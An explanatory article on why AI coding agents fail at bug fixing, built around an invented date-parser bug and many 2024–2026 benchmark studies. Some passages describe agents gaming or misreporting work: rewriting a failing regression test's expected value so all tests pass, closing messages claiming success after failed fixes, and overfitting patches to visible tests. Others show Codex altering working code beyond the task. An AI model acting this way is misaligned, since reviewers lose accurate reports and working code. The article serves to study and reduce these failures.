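# Why AI coding agents misread tasks, choose wrong files and write wrong fixes, and which workflow checks help

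## How does a coding agent work, and where can it go wrong?

A coding agent is a computer program that changes software on request. It is built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Because the model only produces text, the agent also has tools for searching, opening and editing a project's files and for running commands. It works through a task in many small steps with little help from a person. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

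A coding agent usually starts with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to files. In between, it must work out what the issue asks for, which file matters, what causes the fault, how to repair it and whether the repair worked. A wrong answer to any of these questions can look reasonable at the time, and later steps tend to build on it.

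### The loop and the harness

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the tools, runs the commands and manages what the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's harness, which first assembles a prompt. The prompt is the text sent to the model, and it contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, facts about the working folder and the user's request. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a final message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final message.

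In the basic loop, the run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the bug is fixed. The model also generates the closing message, so that message can report success even when the fix has failed.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could test separately. It cuts old tool output down to stubs before summarising anything. It also returns a failed tool call to the model as an ordinary result, so that the run can recover, and adds a reminder when the model keeps repeating the same call. To find where a run went wrong, researchers read its trajectory, the full record of its steps and results.

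### One bug, followed through the loop

An invented example is a program that keeps a sports club's membership list. A user files this issue: "I imported our old member list. Someone born on 12/05/48 now has a birth date in 2048. Two-digit years are broken." The program's date parser, a function that turns typed text into a date, puts the years 00 to 68 in the 2000s and the years 69 to 99 in the 1900s. It also reads membership expiry dates, which are often in the future. A correct fix tells the parser when it is reading a birth date and moves any future birth date back by a hundred years.

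The agent starts by reading the issue. The user's last sentence is easy to misread as a request for the program to stop accepting two-digit years. Rejecting those years with a clear error message is a defensible policy, but it would leave the user unable to import an old list full of them.

The agent next has to find the files, functions and lines that need to change, a step called localisation. A search for "birth date" turns up the file that draws the member's page, where the wrong year appears. If the agent corrects the year there, the page looks right, but the stored date stays in 2048 and everything else in the program that uses it still gets the wrong date.

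Suppose the agent does open the parser and finds a threshold of 68 that someone chose years ago. The threshold looks like the obvious cause, so the agent lowers it to 30. This turns 48 into 1948, as the user wanted, but a membership that runs until 2045 now ends in 1945. No single threshold works for both birth dates and expiry dates, and the actual cause of the bug is that the parser has no information about which kind of date it is reading.

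An agent can find the cause of a bug and still write the wrong fix. It might add a birth-date option to the parser but switch it on only in the code that imports lists. The club's sign-up form calls the same parser, so anyone who types 12/05/48 there is still recorded as born in 2048. A reviewer will have trouble seeing this omission because the missing line belongs in a file the patch doesn't change.

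The last step is to run tests, small programs that execute part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Before making the repair, a careful agent writes a reproduction test, which here enters 12/05/48 as a birth date and checks that the year comes out as 1948. The test fails because of the bug and should pass after the repair. It is also a focused test, meaning that it targets only the behaviour being changed and runs without the rest of the project's tests. The project's existing tests serve as regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. With the threshold at 30, a regression test that checks that the year 45 becomes 2045 now fails. That failure is the best clue in the run that the diagnosis is wrong, but the agent can just as easily assume that the test is failing only because it was written for the old threshold, change the expected year to 1945,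 and see every test pass.

Static analysis, which checks code without running it, would probably not help with any of these patches, because each can be wrong and still be tidy, well-formed code. A linter flags suspicious patterns such as a misspelt variable name, and a type checker checks that each function receives the kind of value it expects.

Real runs move back and forth between steps more than the example does. The Microsoft study *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) labels these steps as exploring, reproducing, probing (trying a change to test a hypothesis), fixing, refining and cleaning up. Failures still fall into much the same order as in the example. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 failed attempts by three models and sorted them into five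 stages: understanding the problem, localisation, strategy and logic, implementation, and validation. In some of the validation failures, the agent's patch was correct but the tests rejected it.

### How a benchmark judges a patch

Most measurements of these errors use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers had already resolved each issue, and their change is the reference patch. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the original SWE-bench's builders kept accepted changes that were linked to a real issue and included new or altered tests, then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the change and passed after it.

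OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark scores coding agents. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests used to check its patch, which are therefore called hidden tests. To resolve the task, the patch must pass every hidden test that failed before the reference patch and passed after it, and every one that passed both before and after. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

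In the sports club example, the patch that lowered the threshold would fail this grading because the test that expects 2045 belongs to the second group. Rewriting that test would not help, since Goel and colleagues note that the grading resets the test files. The patch that repaired only the import would pass unless the developers' tests covered the sign-up form.

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, but it is correct only if it does what the issue requires, including in cases the tests don't cover. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found incorrect patches among those that had passed all of the developers' tests. An agent can produce such a patch through test overfitting, which means writing code that passes the tests it can see but fails on other cases the task requires.

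"Verified" means that people screened the tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three developers reviewing each task, and dropped every task in which any of the three saw a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, which affects how the scores should be read.

### How often agents fail

Goel and colleagues ran 18 recent models in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, and published the results in November 2026. Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 64.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In August 2024, OpenAI's best result with GPT-4o was 33.2%.

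These figures are imperfect estimates of how often an agent would be right on somebody else's project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's earlier models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had material flaws, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for something the issue never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from the issue for some tasks, so at least part of the benchmark was in their training data. In the other study, Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 53 tasks, so it must have passed at least 29 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. It may have guessed some of these correctly and reproduced the published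 fix from training for others.

Agents also resolve a smaller share of longer tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger programming tasks in five languages, Goel and colleagues report resolve rates between 21.2% and 68.1% for the 17 models that solved enough tasks to compare.

Wrong patches are harder to spot on ordinary issues because most patches there are correct. A reviewer who has just approved eight good patches has little reason to suspect the ninth. If it is wrong, there are no hidden tests to catch the error outside a benchmark, and the agent's closing message can read just like the other eight. The reviewer can't learn which tasks are safe either, because the same agent may fail today on a task it solved yesterday.

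### Instructions and enforced checks

People can reduce these errors at three levels. The first is training, where the model's developer changes what the model tends to do. The second is the instructions, which include the issue itself and standing files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that many harnesses load at the start of every session. The third is the workflow around the model, which includes the tools it gets, the checks that run after an edit, and the point at which a person has to approve. Most teams that use an agent can change only its instructions and workflow, but a change at one level can't always replace a change at another. For example, Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on agents changing more code than necessary, in which prompts for minimal edits barely helped at the scale of a whole project. They recommend training and clean-up by the harness instead.

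Coding agents often fail to follow a project's instructions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) took standing instruction files from real projects and wrote scripts to check whether changes made by agents obeyed them. Average compliance across 2,053 instructions was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This sharp split is partly an effect of thin data, because half of the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and a manual check found that only 71.3% of the scripts measured what they should. The average is still consistent with *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), in which agents complied with 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable project policies.

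Agents also follow some kinds of instructions more reliably than others. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents that had to find a project's rules themselves opened the policy file in 3.5% of 347 runs. Every agent verified its work when directly told to. Agents complied less often with rules that required them to hold back, since holding back conflicts with finishing the task.

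Agents can fail to follow instructions because nothing in the basic loop compares the result with the instruction. An instruction is text in the prompt, alongside the issue, the opened files and the output of every command so far, and it only makes some continuations more likely. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In omission, the instruction has no effect on what the model writes, which is more likely when the prompt is long. In override, the model copies a pattern from the surrounding code that conflicts with the instruction. A summary of the history may also drop details that mattered.

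A workflow-level check is ordinary code in the process around the model, and it runs whether or not the model would have done the step itself. In the harness of Fan and colleagues, the file tools block edits to any file that the agent has not read in the current session, reject paths outside the project folder, and run a linter after each edit to a Python file. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature called hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, for example to block changes to protected files. Such a check also makes it possible to know that a step was carried out. If an agent is only instructed to "run the linter", nothing in the finished files shows whether it did, as Voria and colleagues point out.

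Sharma compared the two approaches on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark. With the project's rules present only as text, 67.0% of final patches broke none of them. When the same rules also ran as automatic checks that reported violations back to the agent, 88.3% broke none, and the share of resolved issues rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the checks, because they were also used to count violations in the final patches. The checks also raised false alarms. About one in six of the flagged violations that people reviewed in a sample from existing code was not a violation.

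Although the checks always ran, the figure was only 88.3%, partly because the model still has to fix the problems they report. In 29 of the 300 runs, the agent used up all five rounds of correction. Some changes can also go unchecked. Anthropic warns that a hook on the editing tools does not fire when the model changes a file through a shell command, and if the hook's own script crashes, the action usually goes ahead. Finally, a check detects only what it was written to detect. A harness that ran the sports club's original tests after every edit would always stop the lowered threshold, but it would always let the import-only fix through.

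## Why does the same agent succeed on one run and fail on the next?

Two runs of the same agent on the same issue usually take different steps, even when the project, instructions and model are identical. Most of the differences are harmless, since many routes lead to a correct patch, but some determine whether the bug gets fixed.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, and the software running the model then samples one, meaning it picks at random but favors more probable tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens get picked. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

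Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

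The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 100 billion billion and then subtracting 100 billion billion gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server runs many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar variation between different types and numbers of graphics processors, and almost none when the calculations kept more digits.

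Each source of randomness has its own remedy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed, the starting number for the random picks, makes those picks repeatable but doesn't prevent rounding differences. To prevent those, the server has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Teams that use a model hosted by someone else don't control any of this. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out that the provider can change the software, load and routing at any time. An agent's tools also add some randomness, for example when a command times out on a slow machine.

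### How one early choice changes a run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. An agent's best and worst resolve rates across the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it cut one model's average resolve rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the harnesses.

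Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For the same model, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. From then on, the two runs had different prompts, because everything the model writes is added to its prompt. A different sentence can lead to a different search, which returns different code for the model to work from.

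In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent had to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a long list. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. Then the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent correctly guessed a file's location and searched only that file, but then inserted the new code where it broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole folder, examined the code more carefully and resolved the task. The pair shows that an agent can both solve and fail the same task with the same model and settings. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the bad edit, since many later tokens also differed.

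### How small errors add up

Suppose a run takes 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of an error that would ruin the patch unless repaired. If the agent never repairs its errors, it succeeds only when all 50 steps go right, or about 36% of the time (0.98^50). If it makes errors at the same rate but notices and repairs four in five, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.4% per step, and the run succeeds about 82% of the time (0.996^50).

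This calculation assumes the steps are independent, meaning the chance of an error at step 30 is the same whatever happened in the first 29. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful baseline, not an established law. In practice, one error tends to cause more. If an agent decides early on that the sports club's date threshold is the bug, it will probably write its reproduction test and its fix around that idea. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something like it occurred in 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the set of tasks, though it notes that such judgements are subjective.

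When errors depend on each other, the overall success rate can be higher than the simple calculation predicts. A 50-step run with a 2% error rate per step has one error on average. If the errors are independent, 36% of runs have none. If the same number of errors were concentrated in one run out of every five, with five errors in each of those runs, 80% of runs would have none.

The tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) are chains of up to 20 smaller jobs, in which an agent operates other software by sending it requests. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the jobs when it did them separately. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate job. Another likely reason is that a model that can do the early jobs in a particular system also tends to manage the later ones.

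Longer runs don't necessarily fail more often either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and GPT-6 Astra took 33, yet 26.6% of Opus's runs and 23.4% of Astra's earned full marks. If every step carried the same 2% risk of making the run fail, runs of those lengths would succeed about 4% and 51% of the time. Step counts are hard to compare between models, because one model may do in a single command what another does in several. But even among runs of the same model, the number of steps had little to do with the score.

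The repair rate of four in five is only an illustration, and good measurements of the real rate are scarce. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something the agents later saw or wrote contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover overall. Still, failing agents often seem to have the evidence they need, like the failing regression test in the sports club example.

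### Two ways to score repeated runs

An average resolve rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k, the chance that all k runs solve it. If each run solves a task with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The agent's score on each measure is the average over all tasks.

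Two agents can both average a 50% success rate even if Agent A always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single runs | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 (at least one of three) | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 (all three) | 50% | 12.5% |

Agent B is better for someone who can run it three times and recognise a correct patch, though recognising one is itself difficult. Agent A is better for unattended work if its user knows which half of the tasks to give it.

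In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c out of m runs solved a task, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). For example, if an agent solved a task in three out of five runs, there are ten ways to pick three of those runs. Only one of the ten groups contains only successes, so the estimate for pass^3 is 10%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate for pass@3 is 100%.

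Real agents fall between A and B. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task in every run, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. If each task had had the same result in every run, all three figures would have been 34.4%.

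Models can also differ much more in how consistently they solve tasks than in how many they can solve at all. Across the 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share solved in all five (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

Accuracy can improve without much improvement in consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research and customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. They scored the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Scores stayed low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that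 fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

### Chance failures and repeated failures

In their study of failed attempts, Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 real bug-fixing tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. They used a minimal harness that works through ordinary shell commands. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Grading every patch three times gave the same result each time, so the variation came from the agents and not from unreliable tests.

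Gemini solved 69 tasks in all three runs and another 7 in one or two. It never solved the other 24, which account for 72 of its 82 failed runs. The same reasoning gives a range for the other two models, since each task with mixed results contributes one or two failures and each task never solved contributes three.

| Model | Failed runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved | Failed runs on those tasks |
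|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82 | 7 | 24 | 72 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 16 | 13–18 | 39–54 (56–77%) |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 14 | 21–25 | 63–75 (69–82%) |

For all three models, most failures happened on tasks where the other two runs also failed. Running the agent again helps with a chance error, such as the misplaced code in the Django example, but does little when something in the task misleads every run in the same way. If the phrase "Two-digit years are broken" makes an agent reject two-digit years, ten more runs may produce ten more patches that reject them. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that they are right, because the same model read the same text each time.

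More information can help when another attempt doesn't. In one task, the hidden tests required a number, but the agents supplied the same value as text. Gemini failed that task every time until Jiang and colleagues added a warning about data types to the prompt, and then it passed every time.

Three failures don't prove that an agent can't solve a task. An agent that solves a task one time in three will fail three times in a row 30% of the time, and one that solves it 63% of the time will do so 5% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) makes the same point about longer series, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. In that study, a small model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Another eight runs per task, with modified versions of the agent, solved only seven of the 83, and some or all of those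 could have been luck.

An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time, so Gemini is probably less reliable on some of the 69 tasks it solved on all three runs than those results suggest.

### Repeated runs of newer models

Late-2026 models still vary from run to run. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times per task and counted how often it earned full marks.

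| Model | Runs with full marks | Tasks with at least one such run | Tasks with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |

Opus and Astra have similar average scores, but Opus succeeds less consistently on the same task. About two thirds of Opus's full-mark runs came on tasks where it also fell short at least once, compared with just over a third of Astra's. Opus is closer to the imaginary Agent B, and Astra to Agent A. Fable had the least consistent results on individual tasks but the steadiest overall score, because its good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that an agent will behave the same way each time it works on a particular bug.

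These tasks were deliberately hard, so the results probably look more erratic than they would in everyday work. On 50 tasks in ordinary desktop software, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that results vary most near the limit of an agent's ability, while easy tasks succeed every time and impossible ones fail every time. If so, better models will move the variation to harder tasks rather than remove it. For pass-or-fail results, this pattern is partly arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 98% of the time has little room to vary. However, Rabanser and colleagues looked for a peak in variation on tasks of medium difficulty and usually didn't find one. Consistency tended to either rise or fall steadily as tasks got harder.

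Consistency can also depend on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions in data analysis, GPT-6 Astra got each task in one group right on all three attempts or on none. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts.

All this makes it hard to judge an agent, or a change to its workflow, from a few trials. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had three harnesses, each with two models, improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than the averages varied between combinations. In comparisons of two combinations with three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

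A large benchmark averages out only some of this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about nine full runs of the benchmark with each version of the agent, and a one-point improvement takes about 36. The rise in resolved issues that Sharma found with automatic checks is based on one run per task, so it could be partly luck.

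## How do agents misread what they were asked to do?

An agent can misread a request because it lacks background knowledge, trusts a bad suggestion, or takes the wording too literally. Misunderstanding the problem was the second most common cause of failure in the 243 failed attempts that Jiang and colleagues analysed. For each attempt, they compared the agent's patch with the reference patch, read the trajectory where necessary, and recorded only the earliest error that led to the failure.

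| Stage of the earliest decisive error | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and logic | 90 | 37% |
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Validation | 61 | 25% |
| Localisation | 17 | 7% |
| Running tools | 4 | 2% |

In 40 of the validation failures, the tests rejected a reasonable patch. Misunderstandings account for 35% of the remaining failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misunderstood the problem about as often as it chose a bad strategy, while strategy errors were the largest group for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

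### Missing background knowledge

In 44 of the 71 misunderstandings, the agent misinterpreted the issue or lacked background knowledge needed to understand it. One of these issues concerned HEAD requests in Django. A program sends a HEAD request to get a web page's headers, which include details such as its length, without the page itself. Django's built-in server was sending the page anyway.

Gemini's patch removed the page from the response, but the response could still include a header giving the length as zero. Under the HTTP standard, any length given in such a response must match the page that an ordinary request would return, so a zero wrongly indicates an empty page. The reference patch also removes the header. This rule wasn't in the issue, but a developer who knew the standard wouldn't have needed it there.

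An agent may also not know how a business works. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and recorded what went wrong. In one example, a shop gives 10% off orders over $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A customer who buys two $30 items should save $6 but saves nothing. The code runs without errors, and a test with a single $50 item passes because both rules take off $5. The group doesn't report how often this happened.

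### Trusting a suggestion in the issue

The other 27 misunderstandings came from misleading hints, either in the issue or in old "to do" comments in the code. One example is an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a function that calculates ROC curves. These curves show how well a model's scores separate positive cases from negative ones. For each threshold in a list, the function counts every case that scores at or above it as positive. The curve has to start where no case counts as positive, so the first threshold must be higher than every score.

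The old code set a threshold by adding 1 to the highest score. If the scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, this could give an odd-looking threshold such as 1.9. The issue's reporter suggested limiting the thresholds to 1 as a "potential workaround", and Gemini did that. But a threshold of 1 is too low when the highest score is already 1, so Gemini's patch added 1 again in that case, which gives a threshold of 2 and brings back the original problem. The reference patch uses infinity, which is higher than any score.

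Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user suggests. They propose telling agents to treat suggestions as untested hypotheses, but did not test this. Each of the three models failed exactly nine times because of hints, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared weakness. The matching count may be weak evidence of this, since just three tasks that misled every run would also produce nine failures per model.

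### Taking instructions too literally

A standing instruction can conflict with the task. Faros AI's *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* describes an experiment with six models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real software changes. The prompt told agents not to modify tests, a common rule that stops them from weakening a test to make it pass, but many tasks required new or updated tests. The largest group of failures, 247 of about 4,000 failed checklist items, came mainly from agents that took "do not modify tests" to mean "do not add tests". The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, had 63 of these failures, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 56.

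Faros AI sells a product that performs this kind of analysis, a language model did the grading, and each model ran only once. The agents may not have misread anything, since the checklist penalised them for obeying the prompt. A clearer instruction would tell the agent not to weaken existing tests and to add new ones where the task needs them.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify the print function for progress messages when every module used Python's logging system. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, 90.1% of their choices followed the file.

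Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, but followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of those 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the file to the model as an instruction but the existing code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a command hidden in a web page or a file can't take control of the agent. As a result, the model can give more weight to an outdated description of the code than to the code itself.

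An instruction can also be correct but incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry will charge customers twice.

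One study of 100 real sessions found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. The study also introduced 64 tasks, each with five requirements, to measure whether agents make such inferences. The agent can discover all five from the project's code, records or behaviour, but the opening instruction covers two at most.

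Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often when given a partial instruction instead of a full specification. The tasks were designed around hidden requirements, so the drop is probably smaller in everyday work.

### Why a misreading survives the whole run

Suppose an agent reads "Two-digit years are broken" in the sports club's issue as a request to reject two-digit years. It writes a reproduction test that expects an error message for 12/05/48. The test fails because the program still accepts the date. The agent then adds the error message, the test passes, and the agent correctly reports in its closing message that the program now rejects two-digit years.

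The agent's checks all came out as it expected because it based the plan, the patch and the test on the same reading of the issue. Tests written by the agent can show when the code doesn't do what the agent intended, but not when the agent misread the issue, so running more of them only makes the agent look more reliable.

Evidence against the misreading has to come from somewhere else, such as the user, the project's existing tests, or its data. A folder of old membership lists with two-digit years would suggest the club needs to import them. Agents often don't look for this evidence or don't use it. In the failures Liu and colleagues analysed, some agents fixed the reported case and missed the general rule behind it. Others never opened the record that would have settled the question, and some ran a command that printed the answer but then ignored it.

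### Asking the user first

Asking is the most direct remedy, but agents seldom do it unprompted. Columbia DAPLab describes an agent working on a journal app that needed an access key for an outside service and put in a placeholder instead of asking for the real one. The calls to the service failed, and the user saw a stock sentence instead of a summary.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions can help agents. They used a language model to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code samples. Agents worked from the full issue, from the short issue alone, or from the short issue after questioning a simulated user, which was another language model that had the full text.

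Asking questions raised the resolve rates of all six models, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate with full issues, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Real users would probably help less, because the simulated user always replied and could name the files that needed changing. The prompt also required the agents to ask questions.

In a separate experiment, the agents received either a full or a shortened issue and decided whether to ask questions. One prompt merely allowed questions, while another stressed that they were critical to success.

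| Model | Prompt | Details missing, but did not ask | Issue complete, but asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions allowed | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions critical | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Questions allowed | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Questions critical | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Questions allowed | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Questions critical | 6% | 93% |
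| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt made Sonnet 4 better at telling when it needed to ask. Sonnet 3.5 and Llama mostly asked more often, whether or not they needed to, and Qwen never asked. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask.

Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary and waste the user's time. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had one model ask questions about 250 shortened issues before a separate agent wrote the code.

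| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full issue instead of questions | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model led GPT-5 by only three issues, effectively a tie, but it asked about two fewer questions per issue. Only about 37% of either model's questions were about information that was missing from the short issue and present in the full one. The rest were about details that the agent already had or that the person reporting the bug probably wouldn't know.

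The researchers also trained a version that wasn't rewarded for asking questions users could answer. It asked 2.5 questions per issue, yet the agent solved only 24.4% of issues, barely more than with no questions. Most users can share an error message or their software version, but few can answer a question about the order in which the program's internal components run.

Asking the user also has limited use when the user doesn't know the answer. The agents in Liu and colleagues' benchmark could ask questions, but the shop owner in the payment example doesn't know that the timed-out payments went through, so the agent has to find that in the logs.

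### Writing down the requirements

Before editing anything, an agent can restate the task as a short list of results that someone can check. For the sports club, a good list would be:

- An imported birth date of 12/05/48 is stored as 1948.
- The sign-up form treats the same date in the same way.
- A membership that runs until 2045 still runs until 2045.

Checking the second item would reveal the patch that repaired only the import, and checking the third would reveal the lowered threshold. An agent that had misread the issue might instead write "The import rejects two-digit years", and the user could correct that before the agent wrote any code. But if only the agent reads the list, it will contain the same misreading as the rest of the agent's work.

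The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Liu and colleagues compared two prompts. One told agents to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and the other told them to treat it as evidence and work out the real requirements from the project. The second prompt raised the share of requirements that agents met by 16 to 34 percentage points, but they still did much worse than with a full specification. Having the agent plan before editing did not close the gap either. A user who reviews a plan or a list can easily approve one that leaves out a requirement they don't know about.

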